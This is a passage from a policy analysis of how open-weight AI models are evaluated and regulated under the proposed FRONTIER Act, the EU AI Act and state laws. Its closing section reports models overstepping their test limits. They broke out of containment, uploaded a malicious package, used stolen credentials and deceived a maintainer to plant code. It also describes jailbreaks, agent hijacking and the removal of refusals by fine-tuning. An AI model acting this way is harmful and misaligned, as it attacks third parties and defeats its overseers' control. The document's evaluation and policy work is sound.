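None of this requires a test of each model before release. The text before the U.S. House of Representatives defines an assessment as a review of the developer's risk framework, governance, monitoring and mitigation. An IVO could run its own tests on a model, and a good plan would probably include some, but the developer could release the model without waiting for the results.

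Suppose an IVO files a favourable report on 1 March and the developer publishes the weights of a new model on 20 May. The next regular report is due by 1 September, more than three months after the release. The IVO has continuing access to the company, so it might file a supplemental report before the release, but the developer would have a week to reply and could publish the weights in that time. Only an emergency order would stop the release, and that requires an imminent catastrophe, which is a higher bar than inadequate mitigation.

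The bill gives "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification, meaning a change in how a developer deploys a model that requires a new risk assessment. This covers a company that first sells access to a model and later releases its weights. As with a new model, the developer would have to publish its risk assessments and disclose how far it had used a third party. But it could do so "before, or concurrently with" the release, so the public might get the risk assessment and the weights at the same time.

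In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the bill leaves the release decision to the developer and gives whistleblowers no channel for reporting violations. The lack of a channel would directly affect an IVO, because an employee may be the only person able to tell it about a worrying result that the company has left out of its records.

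Periodic assessment is reasonable for closed models because companies update them constantly, and an evaluator that knows a company well can spot a deteriorating safety practice that no single test would reveal. Testing beforehand matters more for open weights, which the developer cannot repair after release. The Under Secretary, who can set minimum requirements, could require every IVO to test a model before its weights are released. Requiring the developer to wait for the results would probably take an amendment to the bill.

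An emergency order issued after a model's weights were published would by default cover versions that someone had fine-tuned, compressed or merged with another model, as well as later models trained largely on the original's outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knew of the order and acted together with them. It would not bind a stranger who had already downloaded the weights and was working alone.

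### Approval before release, and tests without a licence

The MONITOR Act, another bill before Congress, would keep the IVOs but add government approval before release. For open weights, this would correct FRONTIER's most serious omission, because an official could act on the evaluator's findings while the weights were still private. It would also make that official responsible for a decision that FRONTIER reserves for emergencies. Without published criteria and a time limit for approval, developers would face the same uncertainty as under the unpublished White House framework.

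The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI takes almost the opposite approach to FRONTIER. It ties external evaluation to a particular model but does not license the evaluators. Companies that sign the code commit to having "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test a model with systemic risk as part of their assessment before putting it on the market. The developer itself judges whether an evaluator is qualified, using the code's criteria, which include expertise in the relevant risk, experience testing models and suitable information security.

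The code lets a developer go without external evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the process, or if the developer searched early and still failed to appoint a qualified evaluator. A public call open for 20 business days is one example of such a search. In the second case, the developer must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

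Both exceptions could weaken a mandate to evaluate open-weight models. A new open-weight model might score no higher on dangerous capabilities than an older closed one, yet anyone could run it without the closed model's filters. A safety comparison under the first exception therefore has to include how the developer releases the model. The second exception makes sense while evaluators are scarce, but a developer could benefit from failing to find one. A public list of accredited evaluators would let the AI Office quickly check whether a developer had approached the obvious candidates.

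American states have tried weaker forms of approval. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have had the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers some legal protection. The bill failed, but California's audit laws of September 2026 revived part of the idea. Connecticut chose a pilot with up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs). A pilot of that size could show whether different evaluators reach similar conclusions about the same developer, which would be useful to know before any government makes evaluators' verdicts binding.

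Like Illinois's SB 315, FRONTIER would require an annual compliance audit, and more developers would need this audit than would need to hire an IVO. King points out that the auditor would not need a licence and would certify only that a company was following its own published framework. A developer whose framework allowed it to publish dangerous weights could therefore pass easily.

FRONTIER would also override much of this state activity by barring states from imposing new duties on developers concerning third-party audits, risk disclosure and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists Illinois's SB 315, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as examples of the laws this clause targets. The clause would probably also affect California's new audit rules where they deal with catastrophic risks. A pilot that placed no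 duties on developers could probably continue. The argument for a single national rule is that a developer should not have to satisfy several incompatible auditors, but Congress would end most state experiments before they had shown which kind of audit works.

### Accreditation before the standards exist

In most industries, an accreditation body checks an evaluator against a published international standard, which for testing laboratories is ISO/IEC 17025. A laboratory must show that it is impartial, has competent staff, uses suitable methods and knows how uncertain its measurements are. It must also monitor the quality of its results, for example by comparing them with those of other laboratories.

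ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for organisations that certify products, requires a certifier to be independent of the companies that design and make the product. The person who decides to certify the product must not have taken part in evaluating it. The certifier also needs a document stating the requirements the product must meet, such as a limit on how hot a kettle's handle may get. No equivalent document specifies how much help with a cyberattack an AI model may give.

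The main objection to accrediting AI evaluators now is that an accreditation body would have no firm standards to check them against, and its approval could give weak methods official credibility. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* of September 2025, which covers AI assurance in general and not only frontier models, the British government preferred to begin by developing the profession, with a code of ethics and a skills framework that could lead to certification or registration of individuals. It regarded accreditation of firms as a later step, once standards had matured.

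The objection is much stronger against certification than against testing. ISO/IEC 17025 allows a laboratory to use methods it developed itself if it validates them. An evaluator could therefore seek accreditation to measure how much further training it takes to remove a model's refusals, even if no law defined an acceptable amount. Validation would be the hard part, because two competent teams can get different results from the same model if one is better at drawing out its capabilities. A low score may therefore reflect a weak model or a weak tester.

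FRONTIER's supporters respond differently, by proposing to license a plan instead of a method. The applicant proposes its own techniques, explains how it will update them and loses its licence if they become obsolete. This handles the pace of change well. As King argues, the thresholds in the statute could change without breaking the rest of the system. Fathom, which supports the bill, welcomes a competitive market of verifiers.

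Before licensing a plan, somebody in the Under Secretary's office would have to decide that every element was adequate, which would take much the same expertise as the evaluators have. CAISI, now CAISSI, would be an obvious source of help. The June 2026 discussion draft of the bill would have established it in law and had it develop voluntary standards for AI security, including protection against model tampering, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) adds that the centre's director would have overseen evaluations of American and competing AI systems. The July bill gives the centre no formal role in licensing. King still recommends that Congress invest heavily in it, so that it could supply shared methods while other officials handled licences and enforcement.

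Open weights offer a practical way to judge applicants before the standards are settled. Government scientists could train a hidden dangerous skill, or a safeguard with a known weakness, into a model. The Under Secretary could then give every applicant an identical copy and see which ones found the flaw. Laboratories in other fields already take part in such comparisons, using identical samples. The exercise would test each applicant's plan on a real model before anyone relied on that plan, although an evaluator that finds a planted flaw may still miss one that arose unintentionally.

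## Which open-weight developers each arrangement reaches

The choice between a government institute and a licensed firm matters only for developers legally required to use one. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would probably require few publishers of open weights to hire an IVO. The EU AI Act formally covers more of them, but several of the most important publishers are in China, where neither the EU nor the US can easily collect a fine.

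### FRONTIER's size thresholds

The bill, as the U.S. House of Representatives received it, starts from computing power. A "frontier model" is one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original run. Any developer that has trained such a model, or started to, must report serious incidents to the government and publish a report on each new frontier model, however little it earns. Further duties depend on revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months, including those of affiliated companies:

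- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending must also publish a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department and hire an outside auditor every year.
- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending must do all this and hire a licensed IVO.

A developer needs an IVO only if it exceeds both the spending and revenue figures. A laboratory that spent $12 billion on AI over three years but earned $4 billion would need the yearly audit but not an IVO. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, said the bill focuses only on a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

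Representative Lori Trahan's revised bill of late November may have changed these thresholds, though Hashim and colleagues mention no new ones when they compare it with rival proposals. They report that the revision, unlike the July text, would leave stronger state laws in force. That would add few obligations for small laboratories, because the recent state laws on frontier AI use much the same 10²⁶ threshold, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains in *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

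The July bill lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds but not lower them, which is a serious flaw for open weights. In comments to a Californian working group, the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, warned that thresholds based on training compute go out of date as developers find more efficient methods, give models extra computing power at the time of use, and train models on the outputs of other models (distillation). A laboratory that relies on all three could publish a dangerous model after using well under 10²⁶ operations, and the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold to cover it.

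### Applying the thresholds to real publishers

Few developers disclose how much computing they used for training, but outsiders can estimate it if the model's size and amount of training text are published. The usual estimate is six times the number of parameters active for each token (a word or part of a word) times the number of training tokens. DeepSeek's technical report for V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a thirtieth of FRONTIER's threshold. Newer models may have used much more.

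| Publisher | Has it trained a model above 10²⁶ operations? | Revenue and AI spending over 36 months | Would FRONTIER require an IVO? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Not publicly known; V3 was far below | Not publicly known | Probably not |
| Moonshot | Not publicly known; Kimi K2 (2025) used about 3 × 10²⁴ | Not publicly known | Probably not |
| Z.ai | Not publicly known | Revenue well below $5 billion | No |
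| Alibaba | Not publicly known | Revenue far above $5 billion; qualifying AI spending not publicly known | Possibly |
| Mistral | Not publicly known | Revenue below $5 billion | No |
| Nvidia | Not publicly known | Revenue far above $5 billion; qualifying AI spending not publicly known | Possibly |
| OpenAI | Very probably, among its closed models; its open gpt-oss models (2025) are far below | Very probably above both lines | Yes, but because of its closed models |
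| Smaller US laboratories, such as Ai2 and Arcee AI | No known case | Spending below $1 billion | No |

Whether the bill covers Nvidia depends partly on how the company's spending is classified. The bill counts spending on "artificial intelligence development", and Nvidia could argue that designing chips doesn't qualify.

OpenAI's row shows a gap unrelated to money. An IVO would assess how the company manages catastrophic risk from its frontier models, but gpt-oss does not meet the definition of a frontier model. OpenAI could therefore be under permanent assessment and still publish the weights of a smaller model that the assessment need not cover. A mandate designed for open weights would have to cover each model a large developer intends to publish, or at least those that score highly on dangerous capabilities.

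The bill's wording may also cover companies its sponsors did not have in mind. It counts the original training run together with any fine-tuning that a developer "applies to a preceding foundation model". If someone published a model above the threshold and a start-up fine-tuned it for legal work, a court might add the original run to the start-up's few hours of computing and call the start-up a frontier developer. The start-up would have only the lightest duties, but it would still have to publish a report on each substantially modified model and could face fines of up to $1 million a day.

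Even companies above the highest threshold would not need an IVO until a year after the first one with room for a client received its licence, and the licensing rules could take 180 days. Open-weight releases in roughly the first 18 months after enactment would therefore go ahead without an IVO's assessment.

### When a company publishes the weights of an existing model

The FRONTIER Act counts releasing a model's weights as a substantial modification, and this clause applies to every frontier developer, even one with no revenue. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, confirms that all of them must report on such a modification, with redactions to protect trade secrets or public safety.

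Without the clause, a company could publish the weights of a formerly closed model based on an old assessment that relied on filters and account bans. But a small frontier developer can do the new assessment itself, and the Under Secretary would still have to write criteria for which changes require one.

The definition of deployment excludes handing a model to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate it. A developer can send weights to an institute or a testing firm before release without yet having to publish its report on the model.

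### How the EU Act treats open and foreign models

The EU AI Act's duties apply to any provider, whatever its nationality, that supplies a general-purpose model in the EU in the course of commercial activity, whether for payment or free. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines count uploading a model to a public repository for download as placing it on the market. A Chinese company that posts weights on Hugging Face for anyone to download has therefore very probably placed its model on the EU market.

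A developer can stay outside the EU rules by clearly excluding the EU in its terms. If a European company builds the model into a product for the EU market anyway, the guidelines treat that company as the model's provider. This closes a loophole, but it puts the duties on a business that did not train the model and may know little about how it was made.

Under the Act, developers of open-source models need not keep technical documentation for the AI Office, supply information to companies that build on the model or, if based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. They must still adopt a policy on copyright and publish a summary of the training data. To qualify for these exemptions, a developer has to publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences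 that forbid commercial use or limit the number of users, so some open-weight models do not qualify.

None of the three exemptions applies to a model with systemic risk. The exemptions assume that publishing a model already provides much of the transparency that the paperwork is meant to ensure. But a model's architecture does not show whether the model would help someone make nerve gas, and publication makes misuse harder to stop. Under the Act's recitals, openness is therefore not a sufficient reason to exempt these models. The developer of an open model with systemic risk must evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A foreign developer must also appoint a representative before placing the model on the market.

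The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A model trained with a little over three times the computing of DeepSeek V3 would cross the Act's threshold. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computing, for example because of its capabilities or number of users, so it can cover capable distilled models that the Under Secretary could not. CSIS found that American bills often set a high training threshold, so a laboratory can be required to complete a full risk assessment under the Act while having no obligations under those bills.

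### Weights posted from abroad

Suppose a laboratory in Beijing has trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, earns $200 million a year, and intends to post the weights on Hugging Face without submitting them to anyone for evaluation. FRONTIER imposes no duties on the laboratory because the model is below its computing threshold. The laboratory should already have notified the Commission, evaluated the model and appointed a representative under the EU Act, but it has done none of this.

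Before 1 March, the US centre and the UK AI Security Institute can only ask the laboratory for the model. The laboratory has good reason to refuse, since it would be giving its most valuable asset to a foreign government. If the AI Office knows that the model exists, it can demand documents and access and threaten a fine. The fine is a serious threat only to a company with European customers or property. All three bodies can still prepare by testing the laboratory's previous model.

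An accredited private firm gets access to a laboratory only if the laboratory hires it. The laboratory might do so to win customers abroad, and it might trust a firm in Singapore or Switzerland more than an arm of the US Commerce Department. This is an advantage of private evaluators, though it is hard to say how large. An American IVO would lose most of it, because FRONTIER would require it to send its reports to the Under Secretary and the client at the same time.

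Hugging Face is better placed than either kind of evaluator. It is an American company, and Congress could require it to hold back very large models until the uploader showed an evaluation. FRONTIER puts its duties on developers, but California's failed SB 1047 would also have put duties on companies that provide computing power, as CSIS notes. Hugging Face could determine a model's size from the files but would have to rely on the uploader to report the amount of training. The laboratory's simplest response would be to post the weights on its own website or on ModelScope, Alibaba's hosting site. The rule would make release less convenient for the laboratory and reduce its publicity somewhat, but it would not keep the weights from a determined attacker.

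A procurement rule could give the laboratory a reason to cooperate. If governments and their contractors bought only evaluated models, a developer that wanted their business would have to submit its models for evaluation. OpenAI's plan includes such a rule, but Khan points out that it depends on evaluation methods that do not yet exist. The rule would also have little effect on a laboratory whose customers are mostly Chinese companies and hobbyists.

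From 1 March anyone can download the model, including the evaluators. If the US centre worked as fast as it did on GLM-5.2, it would publish its findings around 23 March. It could then warn the owners of vulnerable systems and help them prepare. An accredited firm could run much the same tests, but without a developer to pay for them, someone else would have to commission them, perhaps a government or a bank that wanted to use the model.

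If the findings were alarming, Hugging Face could remove the official page and every identical copy. Fine-tuned or compressed versions would be harder to remove because they no longer match the original file. The Commission could order a recall, with the same limits as any recall of published weights. Governments could also act against cloud companies that run the model for paying customers, since these companies have offices and bank accounts within reach. FRONTIER would not help with that, because a company that only hosts someone else's model is not its developer. A procurement ban would protect government systems from a model that writes insecure code or contains a hidden backdoor, but it would not affect an attacker running the model at home.

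FRONTIER's reach would not be much better if the same laboratory trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The bill covers entities "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which probably includes a Chinese company that sells access to American customers and may include one that only offers free downloads. The Attorney General could sue, and Alibaba would have to take the suit seriously because it does business in the United States, but a laboratory with no American property could ignore the judgment.

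### Would a mandate burden only domestic developers?

Critics can use this case to object to any mandate. If an American laboratory has to wait a month for its evaluation while a Chinese competitor publishes at once, users will download the Chinese model. The mandate then puts the American laboratory at a disadvantage and reduces the share of open-weight models that anyone has tested before release.

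Supporters of FRONTIER can reply that its thresholds exempt small developers, as the table shows. But this is an awkward defense, because it relies on the bill covering few open-weight developers. The EU has a better answer in principle, since its duties are the same for developers in Beijing, Paris and San Francisco. In practice, a company with staff in Paris will comply more reliably than one that has never had an office in Europe.

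The strength of the objection depends on how the domestic model compares with what people can already download. Delaying an American laboratory's weights by a month prevents very little harm if they are no more dangerous than a Chinese model already in circulation. But if the model is well ahead of every open alternative, the delay protects against a danger that does not yet exist elsewhere, and China's lack of a similar rule is a poor reason to skip the test. A mandate could let a developer publish after a short comparison with the best available open-weight models, and require a full evaluation only when the new model was clearly more capable in a dangerous field.

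The July text of FRONTIER leaves the legal basis for such a comparison unclear. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers help with weapons that is "not publicly available", which suggests that help from a downloadable Chinese model should count as already available. But a separate exclusion for public information applies only when the information comes from "a source other than a foundation model". An American developer could rely on the first phrase and an IVO on the second, and might reach opposite conclusions about the same weights. One argument for the stricter reading is that otherwise each dangerous model posted from abroad would lower the standard for the next one at home. Congress would have to weigh that against the harm to domestic laboratories of delaying a model when an equivalent can be downloaded for free.

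## What testing open weights takes and who has shown they can do it

If a rule requires comparing each new open-weight model with those already available to download, the evaluator must be able to measure both. Besides running benchmarks, the evaluator has to judge what the new model could do after someone has altered it.

### The steps of an evaluation

The evaluator starts by running the model on computers it controls, isolated from outside systems. A mistake in this setup can make a capable model look weak. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 in a compressed form that stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai seemed to serve that form to its own customers. CAISI then compared its results with Z.ai's published scores, which also tested whether the compression affected performance. Before a model is published, there may be no public scores, so the evaluator would need the developer's settings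 and results.

The next step is elicitation, where even the layout of a prompt matters. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower when CAISI left out a short instruction from Z.ai on how to set out an answer. For longer tasks, evaluators put the model inside an agent program that lets it run commands, read the results and try again. The AI Security Institute may also train a model further on the subject under test. It uses separate tasks for elicitation and scoring, because a model trained on the scored tasks would look more capable than it is.

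The evaluator can then measure dangerous knowledge and skill. This is fairly simple in cybersecurity, where an attack on a practice system either works or fails. Biology is harder because evaluators can't ask volunteers to make a pathogen. Instead, they use written questions, sessions in which experts probe the model, and uplift studies, in which people attempt harmless stand-in tasks with and without the model. If 20 out of 100 novices complete such a task with a search engine and 35 out of 100 complete it with the model's help, the model has added 15 percentage points. Without the search-engine group, an evaluator might attribute all 35 successes to the model. The US centre is still deciding how to run these studies and is taking comments on draft practices until 22 February 2027, according to NIST.

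For open weights, the evaluator also has to remove the trained refusals, train the model on the dangerous subject and connect it to useful tools, as a misuser would. It must decide which misuser to imitate, because a hobbyist with one rented graphics card and a state agency with thousands will get very different results from the same weights.

Finally, the evaluator compares the altered model with the best public alternative, which needs the same alterations. If the evaluator removes refusals from the new model but not from the alternative, the release will look more dangerous than it is.

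### Testing a model that someone has modified

Testing only the shipped safeguards could give a reassuring result that means little. CAISI repeated its openly malicious hacking requests to GLM-5.2 using the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals. The model still refused most of the requests, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. A year earlier, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. The two tests are not identical, but Chinese developers seem to have improved their models' refusals. That helps businesses that run the model as shipped but does little against an attacker who edits the refusals out.

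OpenAI tried to measure the worst-case risks of its open gpt-oss models before releasing them in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields, biology and hacking. For biology, they let the model browse the web and rewarded it for good answers on tasks related to creating biological threats. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text.

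The altered model scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to fall short of its "High" danger level in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, it was at most slightly ahead in biology and did not substantially advance what was publicly available. OpenAI then published the weights. The design was sound because OpenAI tested a modified model and compared it with both a danger threshold and the public alternatives. But OpenAI also set the threshold, did the training and decided whether to release the model.

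Outsiders had a small part in OpenAI's study. METR, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang reviewed a draft and some unpublished details of the method, and had an hour to question the researchers. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. Their review was useful, but an independent evaluator under a mandate would need to do the training itself or at least repeat part of it.

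Evidence from 2026 suggests that further training can do far more than remove a model's refusals. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, two months after GLM-5.2. Both versions share the same base model, so the model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain to training applied after the base was complete. GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on exploitation benchmarks, and Z.ai acknowledged that hacking ability had grown faster than it expected. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed publishing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls.

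An evaluator that tested GLM-5.2 only as shipped would therefore have greatly underestimated what its base model could support. Few misusers have Z.ai's staff, data and computing power, so the jump is closer to an upper limit than a forecast of what they would achieve. Still, a government intelligence agency could mount a similar effort, and the outcome surprised even Z.ai.

Some safeguards survive modification better than refusals do. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, including researchers from UK AISI and the non-profit EleutherAI, tested one in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They removed documents related to dangerous biology from the training data, then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The filtering used less than 1% of the total compute. To test tamper resistance, they trained the finished models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over as many as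 10,000 steps. The filtered models showed substantial resistance, more than ten times that of models with safeguards added after training, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. They were also far smaller than GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. Filtering is harder to apply to hacking, because the knowledge needed to attack software overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to write it.

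The study does offer a good way to report tamper resistance, as the amount of training needed to restore a dangerous ability. It also exposes a timing problem for mandatory evaluation. Developers have to filter data before training begins, so if an evaluator finds weak safeguards in the final weeks before release, the developer can add filtering only by retraining the model from scratch.

### What the government institutes have measured

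The American and British institutes have tested several of the strongest open-weight models, mostly after publication. The table gives their estimates of how far each model trailed closed ones.

| Model | Evaluator | Timing | Closest closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | After publication | GPT-5, released about 8 months earlier (all subjects) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | After publication | Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier (short cyber tasks) |
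| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | After publication | GPT-5.2, about 6 months earlier (all subjects); Claude Opus 4.6, about 4 months earlier (cyber) |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | After publication | Claude Opus 4.6, 4 months earlier (short cyber tasks); Claude Opus 4.5, almost 7 months earlier (simulated network attacks) |
| Kimi K3 | Both, jointly | Four days before the planned publication | None named; well below the leading American models in cyber |

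CAISI's 2025 study of DeepSeek was broader. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The oldest DeepSeek model, R1, had been out for eight months by then. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which someone hides malicious instructions in an email or document that the model reads while working for a user. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as the leading American models. The study also covered censorship and Chinese state narratives, which matter to some buyers but reveal little about how dangerous a model's release would be.

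The V4 Pro evaluation shows why outside testing is useful even when a developer publishes its own scores. DeepSeek's figures placed the model about two months behind the American frontier, while CAISI estimated eight months, using nine benchmarks it had committed to in advance. Two of the benchmarks were not public, so DeepSeek is very unlikely to have trained the model on their answers.

CAISI combined benchmark results into one number using a method for scoring school exams. The method assigns each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), so a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results, then converts ability to a points scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by roughly ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260.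 On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance of success under this formula.

A single scale of overall capability can hide a model's unusual strength in one field. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a December 2025 model overall but a February 2026 model in hacking. It detected the difference because it fitted a separate scale for cyber capability. A mandate meant to prevent catastrophic misuse would need a separate scale for each dangerous field.

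UK AISI reached a similar result for GLM-5.2 with different tests. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) describes 70 short tasks, ranging from beginner level to work that calls for ten years' experience. The institute also used The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It found that open models now trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. UK AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* used outside data to put the general gap at 4 to 8 months.

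The institute also measured cost, which affects how many attempts an attacker can afford. At advertised prices, one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The safeguards barely slowed the testing. V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, but the institute got past these refusals by asking again a few times.

The joint test of Kimi K3 comes closest to the evaluation a mandate would require. Moonshot made the model available on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, reports that the model reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the strongest American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On the V8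 benchmark that CAISI had used for GLM-5.2, it never achieved the most serious result, running its own code on the target, while the leading models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

Such a staged release gives an evaluator a few days or weeks to test the model before its weights are released, even if the evaluator has no legal power to demand them. But the evaluator can run only the tests that the hosted service allows. The two institutes could run only a limited selection of tests because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, and they could not examine a modified version of the model because they did not yet have the weights.

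Even in a simple comparison, a model's score can change with the test set-up. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on the V8 benchmark in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint assessment two weeks later. The difference is small, but if a law had set the limit at 22%, the same weights would have passed one test and failed the other. A legal threshold would need a margin of error and a fixed procedure, including the number of attempts and the agent program.

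None of the tests of GLM-5.2, V4 Pro or Kimi K3 included further training to make the model more dangerous. UK AISI acknowledges that it made no special effort to elicit the models' full capabilities and probably underestimated the open models slightly. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions and recorded whether it answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. On this measure, a model that gave detailed but useless instructions would look more dangerous than one that gave a few correct ones.

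Government testers may know more about biology than they publish. In November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, set up TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group that brought together the defence, energy, homeland security and health departments. Scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories, which design nuclear weapons, can recognise a dangerous answer that an outside physicist would miss. The public cannot judge how much their knowledge adds, because the government does not publish the results.

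The American centre also depends on private companies for ordinary computing. Early in 2026 it looked for firms that could quickly set up newly released open-weight models, run them accurately and keep no record of the test data, as Hansen reported for the trade publication MeriTalk. This is sensible for a model anyone can download, but the developer of an unpublished model would have to trust the hosting company, as well as the government, with its weights.

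### What private evaluators have shown

Private firms can test models quickly. The security companies Graphistry and Semgrep both tested GLM-5.2 within nine days of its release. They found it on a par with leading American models at investigating security incidents and finding flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). CAISI needed 22 days for a wider assessment and found the model well behind at turning flaws into working attacks. Both findings can be right, because finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills. A regulator that received only one of these reports could easily misjudge the model's overall hacking ability.

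SaferAI, a non-profit, covered a subject that CAISI's public report had left open and found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both hacking and biology tasks. The model refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* (2026). Together with CAISI's refusal tests, this suggests that GLM-5.2 responds to stated bad intentions more than to dangerous content, which an attacker can exploit by leaving the intention out.

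None of these three evaluators needed Z.ai's permission. A private evaluator studying a closed company's models depends much more on the access it can negotiate. METR got unusually wide access to investigate incidents in which Anthropic's models had broken into real systems during tests. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that METR could see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who were free to share confidential information. The agreement ran for an initial eight weeks, and both sides would have to agree to extend it. While collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found one of the incidents, which its own search had missed.

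Specialist firms also build tests that developers use. Anthropic says outside partners give it more varied scenarios than it could create alone. One partner, the cybersecurity firm Irregular, supplied the environment where these incidents happened.

### Models that reached real systems during tests

In the summer of 2026, developers and evaluators disclosed several cases in which a model attacked computers that were not part of its test. The cases involved private firms, a government institute and a developer.

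| Models | Who ran the test environment | Internet access | What the models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several OpenAI models | Apparently OpenAI | Not intended; the models broke out through an unknown flaw | Entered the systems of Hugging Face |
| Four Claude models | Irregular built it; Anthropic ran the evaluations | Not intended; open because of a configuration error | Broke into real organisations in four separate incidents |
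| OpenAI models | Irregular | Not intended; open because of a configuration error | Broke into a real website with the same name as a fictional target |
| Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | UK AISI | Intended | Took 19 unauthorised actions, including an attempt to plant malicious code |

The OpenAI case is the only one in which the models broke through the isolation. They exploited a flaw in the evaluation infrastructure, then used vulnerabilities to move through OpenAI's systems and then Hugging Face's, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). In the other cases, the models used a connection already open to them.

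Irregular's environment should have had no internet connection. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, where it was available for about an hour. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used stolen credentials to enter a security company's infrastructure.

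Anthropic first described this mainly as an operational failure. After closer analysis, it concluded that its models had acted recklessly and had explained away strong evidence that the targets were real.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models, which the institute had connected to the internet so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. In 10 of the runs, models went beyond the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions. In the worst case, it invented identities to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. The institute had not told the models how they could use the internet, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task seem impossible to solve within the rules.

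The two evaluators also discovered their incidents differently. UK AISI noticed suspicious traffic through its general security monitoring on 28 July, up to three days after the behaviour began, and stopped the runs within an hour. The earliest known incident in Irregular's environment dates from January, but nobody noticed the configuration error until Anthropic searched its own records in July. Irregular told OpenAI about the affected OpenAI tests on 29 July, two days after Anthropic had alerted Irregular (OpenAI, 2026). One institute and one firm are too few to rank public and private evaluators in general, but the cases justify holding both to the same containment rules.

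An evaluator should have to prove that its test environment is closed. Before each series of tests, it could try every possible route to the internet, and an outside inspector could repeat a sample of those attempts. If a test needs online tools, the evaluator can supply copies on an internal server or allow access to only a short list of sites. UK AISI is building network controls of this kind and now requires staff to justify any internet access.

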